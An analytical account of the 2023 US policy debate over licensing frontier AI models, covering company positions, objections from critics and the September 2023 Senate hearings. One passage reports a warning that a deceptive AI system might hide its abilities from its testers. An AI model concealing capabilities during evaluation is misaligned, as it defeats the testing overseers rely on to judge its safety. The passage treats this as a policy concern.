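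Microsoft also wanted to license the data centers where developers train and run these models. Operators would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards, and they might have to report any use of computing power large enough to suggest a major training run. An unlicensed developer would then find it hard to hide, because it would need a licensed company's machines. For ordinary applications, such as a bank's lending software, Microsoft thought existing laws would often be enough.

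The hardest part was deciding which models counted as "highly capable." Like Altman in May, Microsoft preferred a definition based on what a model can do. It suggested using computing power as the measure until researchers had worked out which capabilities should count. Microsoft may have wanted a lower threshold than OpenAI did, because it used GPT-4 as an example of the new class of models that needed new rules.

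Agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI is weaker evidence of the industry's views than agreement between two rivals would have been. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer and had built a supercomputer in Iowa for OpenAI's exclusive use. It also sold cloud computing, so it stood to gain if customers had to use licensed data centers. Microsoft anticipated part of this concern and wrote that model developers could run their own facilities if they met the standards.

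### The case for existing agencies

Google took a different view in its comment to the NTIA, which Newsio (2023) quoted. It favored a "hub-and-spoke approach" over a "Department of AI," arguing that the technology would raise distinct issues in fields such as financial services. Under this approach, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, would advise the regulators already responsible for each sector. The libertarian magazine Reason welcomed the plan in *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* as far better than the licensing that OpenAI and Microsoft had suggested.

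A company could oppose a new agency and still support licensing, since an existing agency could issue the licenses. But Google's plan had no obvious place for a license to build a general-purpose model. A banking regulator, for example, could stop a bank from using a chatbot to approve loans, but it would have no clear reason to decide whether a company could train the chatbot.

IBM rejected licensing more directly, and its position hardened over the summer. At the May hearing, Christina Montgomery conceded that some AI tools might need a license. On June 5, in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) told senators that existing agencies with technical expertise should enforce any new rules. She also opposed giving individuals a right to sue, Hawley's preferred remedy. MeriTalk reported that IBM made the same case to the White House science office on July 7. According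 to Axios, IBM warned in that submission that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle" to AI's complex value chain, in which one company may build a model that many others adapt and sell.

The two camps were closer than they appeared. Microsoft's blueprint approvingly quoted a Google white paper on updating the work of sector regulators, and neither camp objected to applying existing sector laws to AI, such as banking law when banks used it. They disagreed over whether the most capable models also needed their own rules, which would apply before anyone put the models to a particular use.

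### Anthropic, Stability AI and Meta

Anthropic (2023) suggested in its June comment to the NTIA that researchers establish a risk threshold and that the government then require developers to test all models against it. A developer could release a model below the threshold after verifying that it met existing safety standards. If a model exceeded the threshold and the safeguards were inadequate, deployment would halt while regulators reviewed the model. Anthropic also wanted developers to register large training runs in advance.

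How close this came to licensing depends on who would decide when the halt ended. Developers of the riskiest models would in effect need a license if regulators had to approve the new safeguards, but the proposal was closer to a reporting requirement if developers only had to notify regulators. Dario Amodei's July testimony pointed toward requiring approval.

Stability AI, which published open models, thought it was too early to discuss licenses. Its head of public policy, Ben Brooks, told Axios that regulators first needed to know what they were measuring, because a model's risks depend on many things, including its training data and whether it can access the internet. He wanted Congress to give NIST more money for this work. He was also hesitant about any license that "enables a handful of firms to continue cutting-edge research" while shutting out other developers.

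Meta had more reason than most companies to dislike licensing, since it was preparing to expand its open model, LLaMA, from research to commercial use. Yet according to Axios, Meta had not taken a position by July 10. Its alliance with IBM to promote open development, which O'Brien (2023) reported on December 5, came after the board crisis and doesn't show what Meta's position was that summer.

| Company | Position on licensing, May to July 2023 | What it proposed |
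|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported it for future models | Registration of large training runs, then a license to build more capable models |
| Microsoft | Supported it | A new regulator, with licenses for highly capable models and their data centers |
| Google | Opposed a new AI agency | Existing regulators, with advice from NIST |
| IBM | Opposed it | Rules for particular uses, which existing agencies would enforce |
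| Anthropic | Supported something close to it | Mandatory tests, with a halt for models that exceed a risk threshold |
| Stability AI | Hesitant | Better measurement of risk first |
| Meta | No stated position | No proposal on licensing |

Senators were therefore mistaken if they took Altman's testimony as an offer from the whole industry. At most three of these seven companies supported a license or something like it, and two of the three were partners. The companies had also disagreed from the start. Google and IBM had never joined a coalition for licensing, so they did not later abandon one.

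### Did voluntary commitments replace licensing?

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Anthropic were among the seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the White House on July 21. Supporters and skeptics of licensing could both sign because the commitments did not require them to settle their differences over a regulator.

*Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023), the written testimony of Microsoft's president, says the commitments applied to models more capable than released systems such as GPT-4. Companies agreed to "red-team" these models, which means having testers search for dangerous behavior. They also agreed to share information about risks with governments and one another, guard against hackers and disloyal employees, and reward outsiders who reported security flaws. They promised to publish their models' capabilities and limitations, and to use watermarks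 or similar tools to help people recognize AI-generated images and sound.

Much of this overlapped with what a license might have required. OpenAI had suggested that license holders assess risks before release and protect their models, and Microsoft's plan had included outside testing. But a company that broke its promise would not lose the right to operate. A firm that disliked licensing could still sign and show the public that it took safety seriously.

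On July 26, the day after the Senate subcommittee's second hearing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to promote safety, best practices and collaboration (Glenn, 2023, *The need for AGI regulation*). Google could again work with OpenAI and Microsoft on safety without accepting their proposal for a new agency.

Microsoft kept asking for licensing after July, which suggests it did not see these arrangements as a substitute. In September, Smith told the subcommittee that the commitments were a strong foundation but that "we also need laws and regulation," and he endorsed a framework that included licensing. Paul Barrett of New York University had told Axios in July that he feared companies would praise regulation in general and then find fault with every specific proposal. Smith's endorsement of a specific proposal counts against that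 warning, though the proposal was still only a framework.

OpenAI had described voluntary measures as a first step well before the White House announcement. In the May post, its founders suggested that companies could start by adopting parts of what an agency might require, and that individual countries could then make them mandatory. In its June comment, OpenAI saw a role for voluntary commitments "even before new laws are fully implemented." The July commitments fitted this earlier plan, so they are not good evidence that OpenAI had given up on licensing. They may still have reduced the pressure for a law by letting the White House show quick results, though they did not satisfy Blumenthal.

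### Altman's statements from September to November

Altman was still asking for regulation when he visited Taipei on September 25. "We've been calling for regulation, but only of the most powerful systems," he said, according to Insurance Journal. He criticized the technology industry's reflexive hostility to regulation and said he worried about too little of it as well as too much. He gave air travel as an example, saying he was glad he didn't have to judge for himself whether each airplane was safe.

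His examples of what to regulate were extreme. He said that models with 10,000 times the power of GPT-4 and models as smart as human civilization "probably deserve some regulation," but did not explain how he was measuring power. In the reported remarks, he spoke of regulation in general and did not mention licenses.

In an interview on The New York Times' podcast *Hard Fork*, Altman complained of having become a "villain" for this message. The interview took place two days before he was fired, according to the program note. His complaint suggests that he thought he was still making the same argument and that it had become unpopular, at least in the circles he cared about.

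Altman's last public appearance before his firing was at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) CEO summit in San Francisco. *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit* (Mollman, 2023) dates it to Thursday, November 16, but Bloomberg's report gives the day as Wednesday. The moderator, Laurene Powell Jobs, asked how policymakers could regulate AI companies while leaving room for the technology to change. Altman replied that heavy regulation was not needed then "or probably for the next couple generations" (Bloomberg, *Altman Says ‘Heavy Regulation’ on AI Not Needed Yet, But Will Be*, 2023). Once a model could do the work of a whole company, and later of a whole country or the whole world, he said, "maybe we do want some collective supervision around that."

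The rest of his answer, as quoted by New Zealand Herald columnist O'Sullivan, was less relaxed. He said the industry's real concern was how to get "thoughtful guardrails on the real frontier models" without regulatory capture or a halt to open-source development. His message to governments was that "this is going to get really powerful and really scary," and that they would have to "regulate it later." He said this message was very difficult to get right, because it could sound as if he wanted them to ignore the harms AI was already causing.

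### A retreat or the same threshold?

Altman's APEC remarks look like a retreat from his testimony at the May hearing. In May, he told Kennedy that he would form an agency to license developers. In November, he told business leaders that governments could put off heavy regulation for two more generations of models, after which "maybe" some supervision would be needed.

The contrast with June is sharper, because OpenAI had by then written down when a license should apply. Its test would have required one for the first model to surpass those already shown to be safe. But under the timetable Altman gave at APEC, that model and probably the next would escape heavy regulation. OpenAI had taken nearly three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a couple of generations could easily have meant five years or more. OpenAI had also argued in June for getting "ahead of trends at the frontier," which is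 hard to reconcile with a plan to regulate later.

But Altman had never asked for licenses on current models. He told Hirono at the May hearing that he had future systems in mind, and the company's post six days later explicitly exempted anything below a high threshold. The June comment was about "future generations" of models. By this account, his position was the same in November as in May, and people noticed the exemption more because in November he mentioned it first.

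The two questions also differed, as Kennedy had asked for specific reforms, whereas Powell Jobs asked broadly about balance, which was more likely to produce a general answer. "Heavy regulation" is also vague. Altman may have meant the kind of international supervision OpenAI had proposed in May, in which case he was not ruling out a lighter national license in the meantime. His call for guardrails on "the real frontier models" somewhat supports this interpretation.

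The second reading explains why Altman exempted current models, but it doesn't explain how far he had raised the threshold. Regulating a model slightly more capable than GPT-4 is very different from regulating one that can do the work of an entire company. The Taipei remarks make it less likely that he misspoke at APEC. If each generation were 100 times as powerful as the last, a model with 10,000 times the power of GPT-4 would be two generations away, which matches what he said in November. The figure was casual and is weak evidence, but on both occasions he put the need for regulation well beyond the next model.

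Altman had therefore probably softened his position by late September, treating licensing as less urgent and favoring a higher threshold for it, though he kept to the same principle. OpenAI had not disowned its June comment, so this was a change of emphasis by its chief executive, not a formal reversal. His remarks in Taipei are not evidence that he already opposed requiring government approval, as he did in 2025. The board crisis can't have caused the shift, because it was already visible in those remarks almost eight weeks before the board fired him.

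## What objections to licensing were made before November 2023, and did lawmakers take them up?

Critics had published the main objections to licensing by mid-July 2023, four months before the board crisis. They argued that licenses would entrench the largest companies and endanger open models, that nobody knew how to decide which models to cover, and that Congress should first deal with the harms AI was already causing. The worry about large companies clearly reached lawmakers. Hawley shared it, but he still supported licensing and treated the worry as a reason to keep the license light.

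### A moat around the largest companies

Objections to licensing began within days of Altman's testimony. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, told the Washington Examiner that a new agency would be "extremely costly" for startups, which might not have the time or money for the legal process. The same week, Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, argued in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* that Altman could easily favor licenses because OpenAI was already established and had billions of dollars behind it. The group didn't think a size threshold would solve the problem, since a startup would then have a reason to stop growing to avoid the costs.

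Some of this early criticism addressed a broader license than Altman wanted. The Washington Examiner interpreted his proposal as covering products such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, not future systems. Hawley's June principle had no threshold, so critics soon had an actual proposal for a broader license to oppose.

Some people who wanted more regulation also objected to licensing. In Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, published on June 15, Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, compared a federal license to a castle moat with the drawbridge pulled up. He argued that a challenger that needs a license must persuade officials before it can sell to customers, and that big companies have the political influence to sway those officials. Wheeler still wanted a new agency to enforce codes of conduct, and he said some form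 of licensing might have a role.

Guha and colleagues looked for evidence in fields that already require government approval. One study they cite put the median cost of bringing a new drug or biological treatment to market at $985 million. That figure is a loose guide to AI, because a drug company would have to spend much of the money on research even without a regulator. Another study found that makers of novel medical devices faced meaningful competition only from incumbents. A White House report found that occupational licensing reduced employment in the licensed occupations, but studies of some previously unregulated health care jobs found that quality improved.

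The best reply came in July from *Frontier AI Regulation*, written by academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, among others. The paper supported licensing only for the highest-risk activities, and only if other rules proved inadequate. Training the most advanced models already cost tens of millions of dollars, so the paper argued that a developer able to train one could probably afford to comply. The government could subsidize compliance for smaller organizations and intervene against abuses of market dominance. To limit regulatory capture, the paper suggested consulting many interest groups, relying on independent experts and making officials wait before taking industry jobs.

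This reply is convincing for a small firm that builds products on someone else's model, since it would never need a license. It is less convincing for a well-funded newcomer trying to overtake OpenAI, the kind of rival an incumbent has most reason to fear. Such a company could pay the fees but would have to wait for approval while its competitors sold models that were already approved. The paper conceded that regulation can increase the power of incumbents even when regulators are experts.

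Americans for Prosperity also saw licensing as a way to control speech. It asked whether officials would license a chatbot from Tusk, a conservative search engine. In Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published the week of the May hearing, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski raised a related constitutional problem, that courts would probably strike down a law requiring a license to generate political speech with AI. A license based on whether a model could help build a weapon would be easier to defend. Even so, *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledged that narrow political interests could abuse the power to refuse permission, and it called for checks and balances without specifying them.

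### The threat to open models

On July 10, Axios reported fears that open models would be the first casualty of licensing. Licensing depends on someone staying in control of the model, and the developer of an open model gives up control on release. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called Meta's LLaMA the "canary in the coal mine." *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, a TIME article excerpted by the R Street Institute, reports that he also thought stopping unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance and doubted that China would follow the same rules.

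The fullest defense of open models appeared on the same day as the Axios article. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that licensing could make things worse even if AI became powerful enough to threaten a catastrophe. He began from the claim that nobody can make a general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, safe against misuse. A regulator that insists on safety must therefore, he reasoned, keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. But people inside the licensed companies would still have the full model, as would anyone who could steal it or spend about $100 million to train another. If AI became as powerful as some experts feared, Howard wrote, these few groups could become more powerful than any state.

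Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use models. He favored liability for those who cause harm, along with disclosure and safety checks when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He saw no reason to regulate training, because a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* agreed that open models could be an important public good, since they cut costs and let academics study large systems. But it compared dangerous models to security flaws, which researchers don't disclose until the affected company has had time to release a patch. Running a model is far cheaper than training one, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build it. Meta had shared LLaMA only with researchers who applied for access, but within a week users had posted it on several websites. The paper also pointed out that Howard's distinction between training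 and use is less clear in practice, because companies test models and use them internally before release.

The two sides disagreed most about what would happen if everyone had a powerful model. Howard expected defenders to benefit, because more experts could find threats and counter them, as they had in cybersecurity. The paper left open whether future models would help attackers or defenders more, which nobody could settle in 2023.

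The paper did give open developers a more immediate reason to worry. Someone could take an open model trained just below a computing threshold and train it further until it passed the threshold. The paper suggested, as one possible solution, minimal requirements for releasing models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of that much computing. A rule written for a handful of frontier companies could then also apply to many open developers.

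### Which models to cover

A licensing law has to tell developers whether they need to apply, and computing power was the easiest measure to use. On June 10, 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explained in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* why that measure would not work for long. As hardware and algorithms improve, the cost of training a model with any given ability falls. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same level of performance became 44 times cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of the time, could be trained for less than $1 million. Its training had taken 384 chips and 60 days. At the cloud prices they quote, this comes to between about $800,000 and $2.3 million, so their estimate is plausible for a bulk buyer but toward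 the low end.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that a threshold would work for a few years at most, because after that too many people could afford to train a covered model for the government to watch them all. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry. Both objections can be true, but only if some developers obey the rule, since a rule that everyone ignores does not keep competitors out. Law-abiding startups could realistically obey it while criminals and foreign developers ignore it, which would be a bad outcome.

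In a November brief, Stanford HAI added that developers could get around a threshold by training several models below it and combining their outputs. A small model might also be dangerous on its own. In the longer essay behind that brief, Guha and colleagues argued that officials would struggle even with models above the threshold. Crash tests work because engineers know how people use cars, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Developers also update their models often, so a regulator would have to decide which changes were big enough to require a new license. Even the FDA, with decades of practice, took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard drug application in 2018.

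The Understanding AI article had also warned in May that a system good enough at deception to be dangerous might be able to hide its abilities from the people testing it. It recommended waiting a year or two before passing a major law, and funding research on AI's harms in the meantime.

*Frontier AI Regulation* devoted an appendix to the problem of defining which models to cover. One option was to cover any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual steps of arithmetic). This rule would be simple and objective, and a developer would know before training whether it applied. Another was to cover only models expected to outperform those already shown to be safe, much as OpenAI had proposed in June. But the paper said that none of its options was fully satisfying and that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law. It also said that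 if millions of people became able to build such models, regulators might do better to focus on how models were used and on protecting society from dangerous uses.

Supporters of licensing answered this objection least well, partly because they agreed with much of it. A threshold would have to change over time. If regulators lowered it as training became more efficient, it would still cover the same dangerous abilities, but more and more developers would need licenses. If regulators raised it as the frontier advanced, newcomers would be spared, but older models could spread without a license, even if some were dangerous.

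### Existing harms

Licensing mainly targeted dangers that released models did not yet seem to pose. Wheeler warned in June that fears of a dystopian future should not distract policymakers from the systems companies were then building. Scammers were already using AI, which could imitate a relative's voice from three seconds of audio, and AI could also make hiring more discriminatory. Existing laws against fraud and discrimination covered many of these cases. Americans for Prosperity agreed and noted that four federal agencies had promised in April to enforce their laws against AI companies.

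Guha and colleagues questioned whether licensing would reduce the catastrophic risks that concerned its supporters. They recalled that a breakthrough in synthetic biology in 2010 had led to a congressional hearing and fears that amateurs would engineer viruses at home, but the feared disasters did not follow. In 2023, an MIT exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour caused similar alarm about pandemics. The Stanford team found that Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers. If the danger lay in poorly regulated laboratories, they argued, Congress might achieve more by regulating those.

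*Frontier AI Regulation* replied that governments should also urgently address current harms and that licensing would be only one part of a wider policy, which included closer checks by companies that make DNA to order. The reply is logically sound, because licensing future models does not prevent a law against biased hiring software. It is less persuasive as advice to Congress, which rarely passes technology laws. A senator who expected to pass only one AI bill could reasonably choose one about harms already occurring.

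### The opposition organizes

Most of these critics were academics, writers or policy analysts. Opponents of regulation within the industry became more visible after President Biden signed his executive order on AI at the end of October. The following week, the Sun Journal described a growing group of venture capitalists, heads of midsize software companies and open-source advocates who were pushing back. They accused Google, Microsoft and OpenAI of supporting regulation to protect their lead. Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, thought the debate had not included enough small companies and warned against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy."

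The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden a letter of concern. The signers included Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, Arthur Mensch of the French AI developer Mistral and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, complained that making AI companies report to the government would probably make new technology slower and more expensive to develop. Licensing would have required much more of companies than reporting, so these executives were very unlikely to accept it.

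The big companies responded with restraint. A Microsoft spokesperson pointed to Brad Smith's testimony in favor of licensing. OpenAI referred the newspaper to a tweet in which Altman supported rules for established companies working on powerful models but cautioned governments against damaging competition.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who helped found Google's AI lab, thought that talk of human extinction was giving governments cover to pass regulations. He told the newspaper he regretted not pushing back harder. In the week of the firing, he made his case at the APEC meetings in San Francisco, where Altman was also speaking. Ng wrote in a newsletter, *Keep Open Source Free!*, that governments should not outlaw open-source software or pass rules that stifle it. By then, Altman had included two of his critics' main concerns, regulatory capture and open-source development, in his own message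 at APEC.

Casado said that most AI engineers and entrepreneurs had watched the debate from afar while they concentrated on their companies. If he was right, lawmakers had heard relatively little from them over the summer. The executive order drew them into the debate less than three weeks before the board crisis. This timing is a problem for the backlash explanation, because any success the campaign had in the following months could easily look like a result of the firing.

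### What reached Congress

Hawley himself raised the risk of regulatory capture at the May hearing. By July he had told Axios that a license only major companies could satisfy would "defeat the purpose," and he wanted one closer to disclosure. The objection therefore weakened the proposal but did not lead any sponsor to abandon it.

Licensing's two main sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, did not take up the objection about open models. On June 6, they wrote to Meta demanding answers about the leak of its model and warning of misuse. Guha and colleagues cite the letter as an example of pressure to ban or restrict open models above a certain capacity. The two sponsors seem to have seen the leak as a reason for more control, whereas listening to people like Howard would more likely have made them cautious about licensing.

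At the May hearing, Ossoff and Hirono raised the problem of deciding which models to cover, but neither rejected licensing because of it. The Washington Examiner reported that month that some committee members had hesitated over a new regulator because it might put the United States at a disadvantage to other countries. But the senator it quoted, Chris Coons, was asking how to promote AI that supports open societies, and he didn't mention an agency or a license in the quoted remark.

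The broadest evidence is the Axios article of November 21, which reported that some in Washington suspected licensing would protect big players from startups. It added that OpenAI's warnings about artificial general intelligence had "rubbed some offices the wrong way." Some on Capitol Hill saw these warnings as a distraction from bias, discrimination and AI's effects on workers.

Axios published this four days after the firing, but it was describing opinions formed earlier, so it supports the view that licensing had already met resistance in Congress. It gives little indication of how much, because it names none of the offices and gives no number, and "some in Washington" could include lobbyists and think tanks. It also says that Altman had made a largely positive impression on lawmakers and staff during his more recent visits. Together with Hawley's comments, the article establishes that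 the capture argument had reached Congress before the crisis, but not that it had persuaded many people there.

### Did the objections depend on distrust of safety advocates?

Most objections to licensing made before November 2023 did not depend on opinions of effective altruism. People who called licensing a moat distrusted large companies and suspected Altman of using safety to protect his business. Altman's firing gave them no new evidence for that suspicion, since the directors who removed him were the ones accused of going too far for safety. Howard's argument assumed that licensing advocates might be right about AI's power. Narayanan and Kapoor's case about falling costs and the Stanford team's doubts about government expertise did not depend on views of effective altruism either.

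The board crisis is more closely connected to the objection about existing harms. Lawmakers are more likely to spend time on future models if they trust the judgment of the people warning of catastrophe, so the crisis could have strengthened this objection by making those people look reckless. But the irritation that Axios described and Ng's dismissal of extinction risk both predated the crisis.

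Some opponents combined the charges. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Jeffries accused AI executives of seeking regulatory capture through licensing and, in the same passage, attacked effective altruists and "AI Doomsday cultists" for wanting to stop open-source work. A reader who accepted both charges would have seen Sam Altman's firing as confirming one of them.

Howard's criticism was more typical of the published case against licensing. He complained about commercial interests, noting that *Frontier AI Regulation* had many authors with ties to OpenAI and Google. He had also given feedback on the paper, and both he and Helen Toner appear in its acknowledgments, so at least some critics and safety advocates were discussing the proposal directly.

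Wheeler repeated his objection in February 2024, in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). This time he drew on his years at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. In his experience, these licenses had come to protect the businesses that held them more than the public. They had not stopped unlicensed broadcasters either. The FCC shut down one pirate station that consisted of a laptop and a radio transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic, and Wheeler expected free open models to make "pirate AI" possible in the same way. He did not mention the OpenAI board.

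## What did the September 2023 hearings and Schumer's first forum show?

In the week of September 8 to 15, 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a plan for AI licensing, and two prominent Republicans, Ted Cruz and Marco Rubio, publicly opposed the idea. Blumenthal and Hawley released the plan on September 8 as part of their framework for an AI law, and they presented the framework at a hearing on September 12. The next day, Schumer brought technology executives and some of their critics to the Senate. They all agreed that the government should regulate AI, but they did not all agree that it should issue licenses. None of the senators who had backed licensing over the summer withdrew their support that week, and no other senator endorsed it at the hearings.

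### What the framework proposed

The framework, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, has five parts, the first of which is licensing. Licensing would apply to companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition.

The senators went further than Altman by naming GPT-4, since he wanted to license only future systems. They were closer to Microsoft, which had also used GPT-4 as an example in its May blueprint. The high-risk category was broader still, because it depended on how people used a model rather than how capable it was. A small company selling facial recognition software would need a license even if its model had cost very little to train. The senators set no threshold for computing power and made no exception for small companies or open models, although Hawley had wanted a light license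 in July.

To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over how it collects and uses data) and reporting harmful incidents. An independent oversight body would run the system and could audit companies that applied. It would also keep a public database of models and their failures, and report on AI's economic effects, including those on jobs.

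Some of the details addressed the doubts both senators had expressed in May. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff were meant to limit regulatory capture, Hawley's main worry. The senators, both former state attorneys general, also suggested letting state attorneys general enforce the rules so that enforcement would not depend on one federal agency.

Congress could have passed the other four parts without creating a license, so a senator could like much of the framework and still reject its first part. People harmed by AI could sue the company responsible, and Section 230 would not protect the company. Export controls would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would have to disclose their models' limitations, and people would have a right to human review of important decisions made by AI.

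### "Register" or "license"?

The senators were inconsistent about whether companies should be licensed or registered. They called for a "Licensing Regime" in their heading, but in the sentence below it they proposed requiring companies "to register with an independent oversight body." In the next sentence they returned to licensing and made it conditional on the four programs.

The senators probably did mean a license, since there would be little point in auditing "companies seeking licenses" if the body had to approve all of them. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in the Associated Press report *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, also understood the plan to mean that the body would audit certain systems before granting a license. But the senators never wrote that the body could refuse or revoke a license. They also didn't say whether a company needed the license before training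 a model or only before releasing it.

Another gap was that the license conditions covered a company's procedures but not the safety of its models. A developer would need a testing program, but its models wouldn't have to pass the tests. Altman, Marcus and Amodei had all told the subcommittee that models should have to pass safety tests before release. Under a literal reading of the framework, a company that followed the required procedures might qualify for a license even if its model was dangerous. CSET pointed out that licensing AI developers properly would first require defining the safety standards and harms involved.

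An outline can reasonably leave such details for later, and Blumenthal said at the September 12 hearing that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and wanted comments. The loose wording may also have helped them agree, since Hawley had wanted a lighter license than Blumenthal.

Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, reported that Blumenthal had told CT Insider he wanted to turn the outline into a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of the year. At the hearing, he said "we hope" to achieve legislation in that time, then changed it to "I hope." Mintz's *Leader Schumer Holds the Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023) attributed the hope to both senators, but Blumenthal's correction suggests that he didn't want to commit Hawley to his timetable. The Associated Press incorrectly wrote that the pair had already "introduced legislation" to require licenses. They had introduced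 a bill on lawsuits in June, but their licensing plan was still a framework.

### The Judiciary hearing of September 12

"Make no mistake, there will be regulation," Blumenthal said when he opened his subcommittee's third hearing on AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. "The only question is, how soon and what?" He planned more hearings, saying that the way to build a coalition was to give colleagues the information they needed, so he evidently didn't think his coalition was large enough yet.

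Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, strongly supported the plan. He called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios," though he said it would not solve every problem. He wanted developers to get government permission before releasing the most advanced models and the riskiest applications.

Smith and Blumenthal also agreed on how a new body would work with existing agencies. Smith didn't want to move drug approvals from the FDA to an AI regulator, so the FDA would need its own staff who could assess AI. Blumenthal said the same of the agencies that oversee aircraft and consumer products, but he wanted a separate body to adapt their rules and write new ones where necessary. This partly answered Google and IBM, which had argued for relying on existing agencies. Communications Daily ran the headline *Blumenthal, Microsoft President Agreed on Need for AI Licensing*, but Microsoft's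 support wasn't new, since it had been asking for licensing since May.

Jon Ossoff asked the most useful questions, including whether Smith's proposed license would be for training a model, selling it or using it. Smith said it should mostly be a license to deploy. He compared a future model, which he called "GPT-12," to a new Boeing airplane, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before an airline can fly it. He said developers might also have to tell the regulator when a large training run began and ended. His plan did not address the risk that a model could be stolen before release.

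Ossoff also asked which models a law should cover, much as he had asked Altman in May. Smith said something like GPT-4 was relatively easy to regulate because few such models existed. He was more concerned that a university researcher might build a cheap open model that did four things well, one of which could help someone create a dangerous virus. Smith called this a "conundrum" and did not offer a solution.

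Ossoff reminded the witnesses that Congress would have to define the scope of any law in words, but four months after the first hearing, supporters of licensing still could not tell him who would need a license. He had not settled on licensing himself, since he referred to products that would be subject to "a licensing arrangement or wherever we land."

William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, also spoke favorably of licensing, but he meant licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors, which he said could face "enhanced licensing and certification requirements when necessary." For example, he thought a system that chose medical procedures needed closer regulation than one that controlled a building's temperature. He did not want officials to control the creation of general-purpose models. He said that people could carry most models on a large USB drive and that developers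 could train them in any country. He dismissed the idea of an artificial general intelligence escaping human control as "science fiction."

Nvidia had a commercial reason to resist limits on training, because developers trained their models on its chips. But Smith had also said that the license should come at deployment. The two men mainly disagreed over whether a general-purpose model needed its own license.

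The third witness, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, worried that Congress would do too little. He considered audits, assessments and certifications necessary, but warned that they were "half measures" that companies could turn into box-checking exercises. He did not discuss licenses at the hearing, but his warning applied to the framework, since a company could hold a license by maintaining the right programs. Hartzog wanted Congress to ban some uses outright, including emotion recognition and predictive policing, and he applauded Blumenthal and Hawley for combining several kinds of remedy.

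Seven senators attended, two more than in July, but most had priorities other than licensing. Hirono, who had been open to licensing in May, asked what a full measure would look like for a technology so "ubiquitous," given that other regulators already covered many of its uses. She then turned to disinformation about the Maui wildfires and to job losses. Klobuchar focused on elections and journalism, and Blackburn on foreign influence campaigns and surveillance.

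Hawley hardly discussed licensing either, although his name was on the framework. He questioned Smith about children using Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the loss of working-class jobs and the company's research centers in China. When Smith argued that "a licensing obligation" would mean parents did not have to rely on trust, Hawley pointed out that none existed yet. He wanted Microsoft to protect children immediately by raising the chatbot's minimum age from 13.

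Kennedy was the most skeptical about passing a major law. He said the Senate was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill and was more likely to take "baby steps." He proposed one such step, a bill with Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii that would give consumers the right to know when AI had generated content and who owned the system. Kennedy had been curious about a licensing agency in May but preferred a disclosure rule by September. This change fits the idea that senators were turning to milder measures before the board crisis. It is weak evidence of falling support, however, because he had never endorsed licensing.

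### The Commerce hearing on the same afternoon

Another Senate hearing on AI, held by the Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection, began at almost the same time. It focused on transparency, and two of the witnesses represented the technology industry. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows that nobody at the hearing proposed a license for AI models or their developers. Licenses came up only in relation to copyright, when a witness discussed companies paying to use creative work.

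Victoria Espinel, head of the software trade group BSA, offered senators a way to regulate AI without creating a licensing agency. She wanted Congress to pass a law requiring companies to assess the likely effects of AI before using it for important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. Companies would also have to run risk management programs and publicly certify that they had met the requirements. Much of this resembled the conditions in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, but companies would certify their own compliance and would not have to wait for permission.

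Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another trade group, was more cautious. In *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer* (2023), he argued that Congress should legislate only where existing law failed to deal with a specific harm. He wanted Congress to first examine how laws on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products already applied to AI. He also warned that the cost of computing for AI training was falling by an estimated 70 percent a year, which would make it easier for developers to leave countries with strict rules.

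The lack of interest in licensing partly reflected the hearing's subject. Even so, when Espinel had a chance to recommend the kind of law she wanted, she chose impact assessments. Krishnan, a Carnegie Mellon professor who testified beside her, proposed independent reports on how high-risk systems perform.

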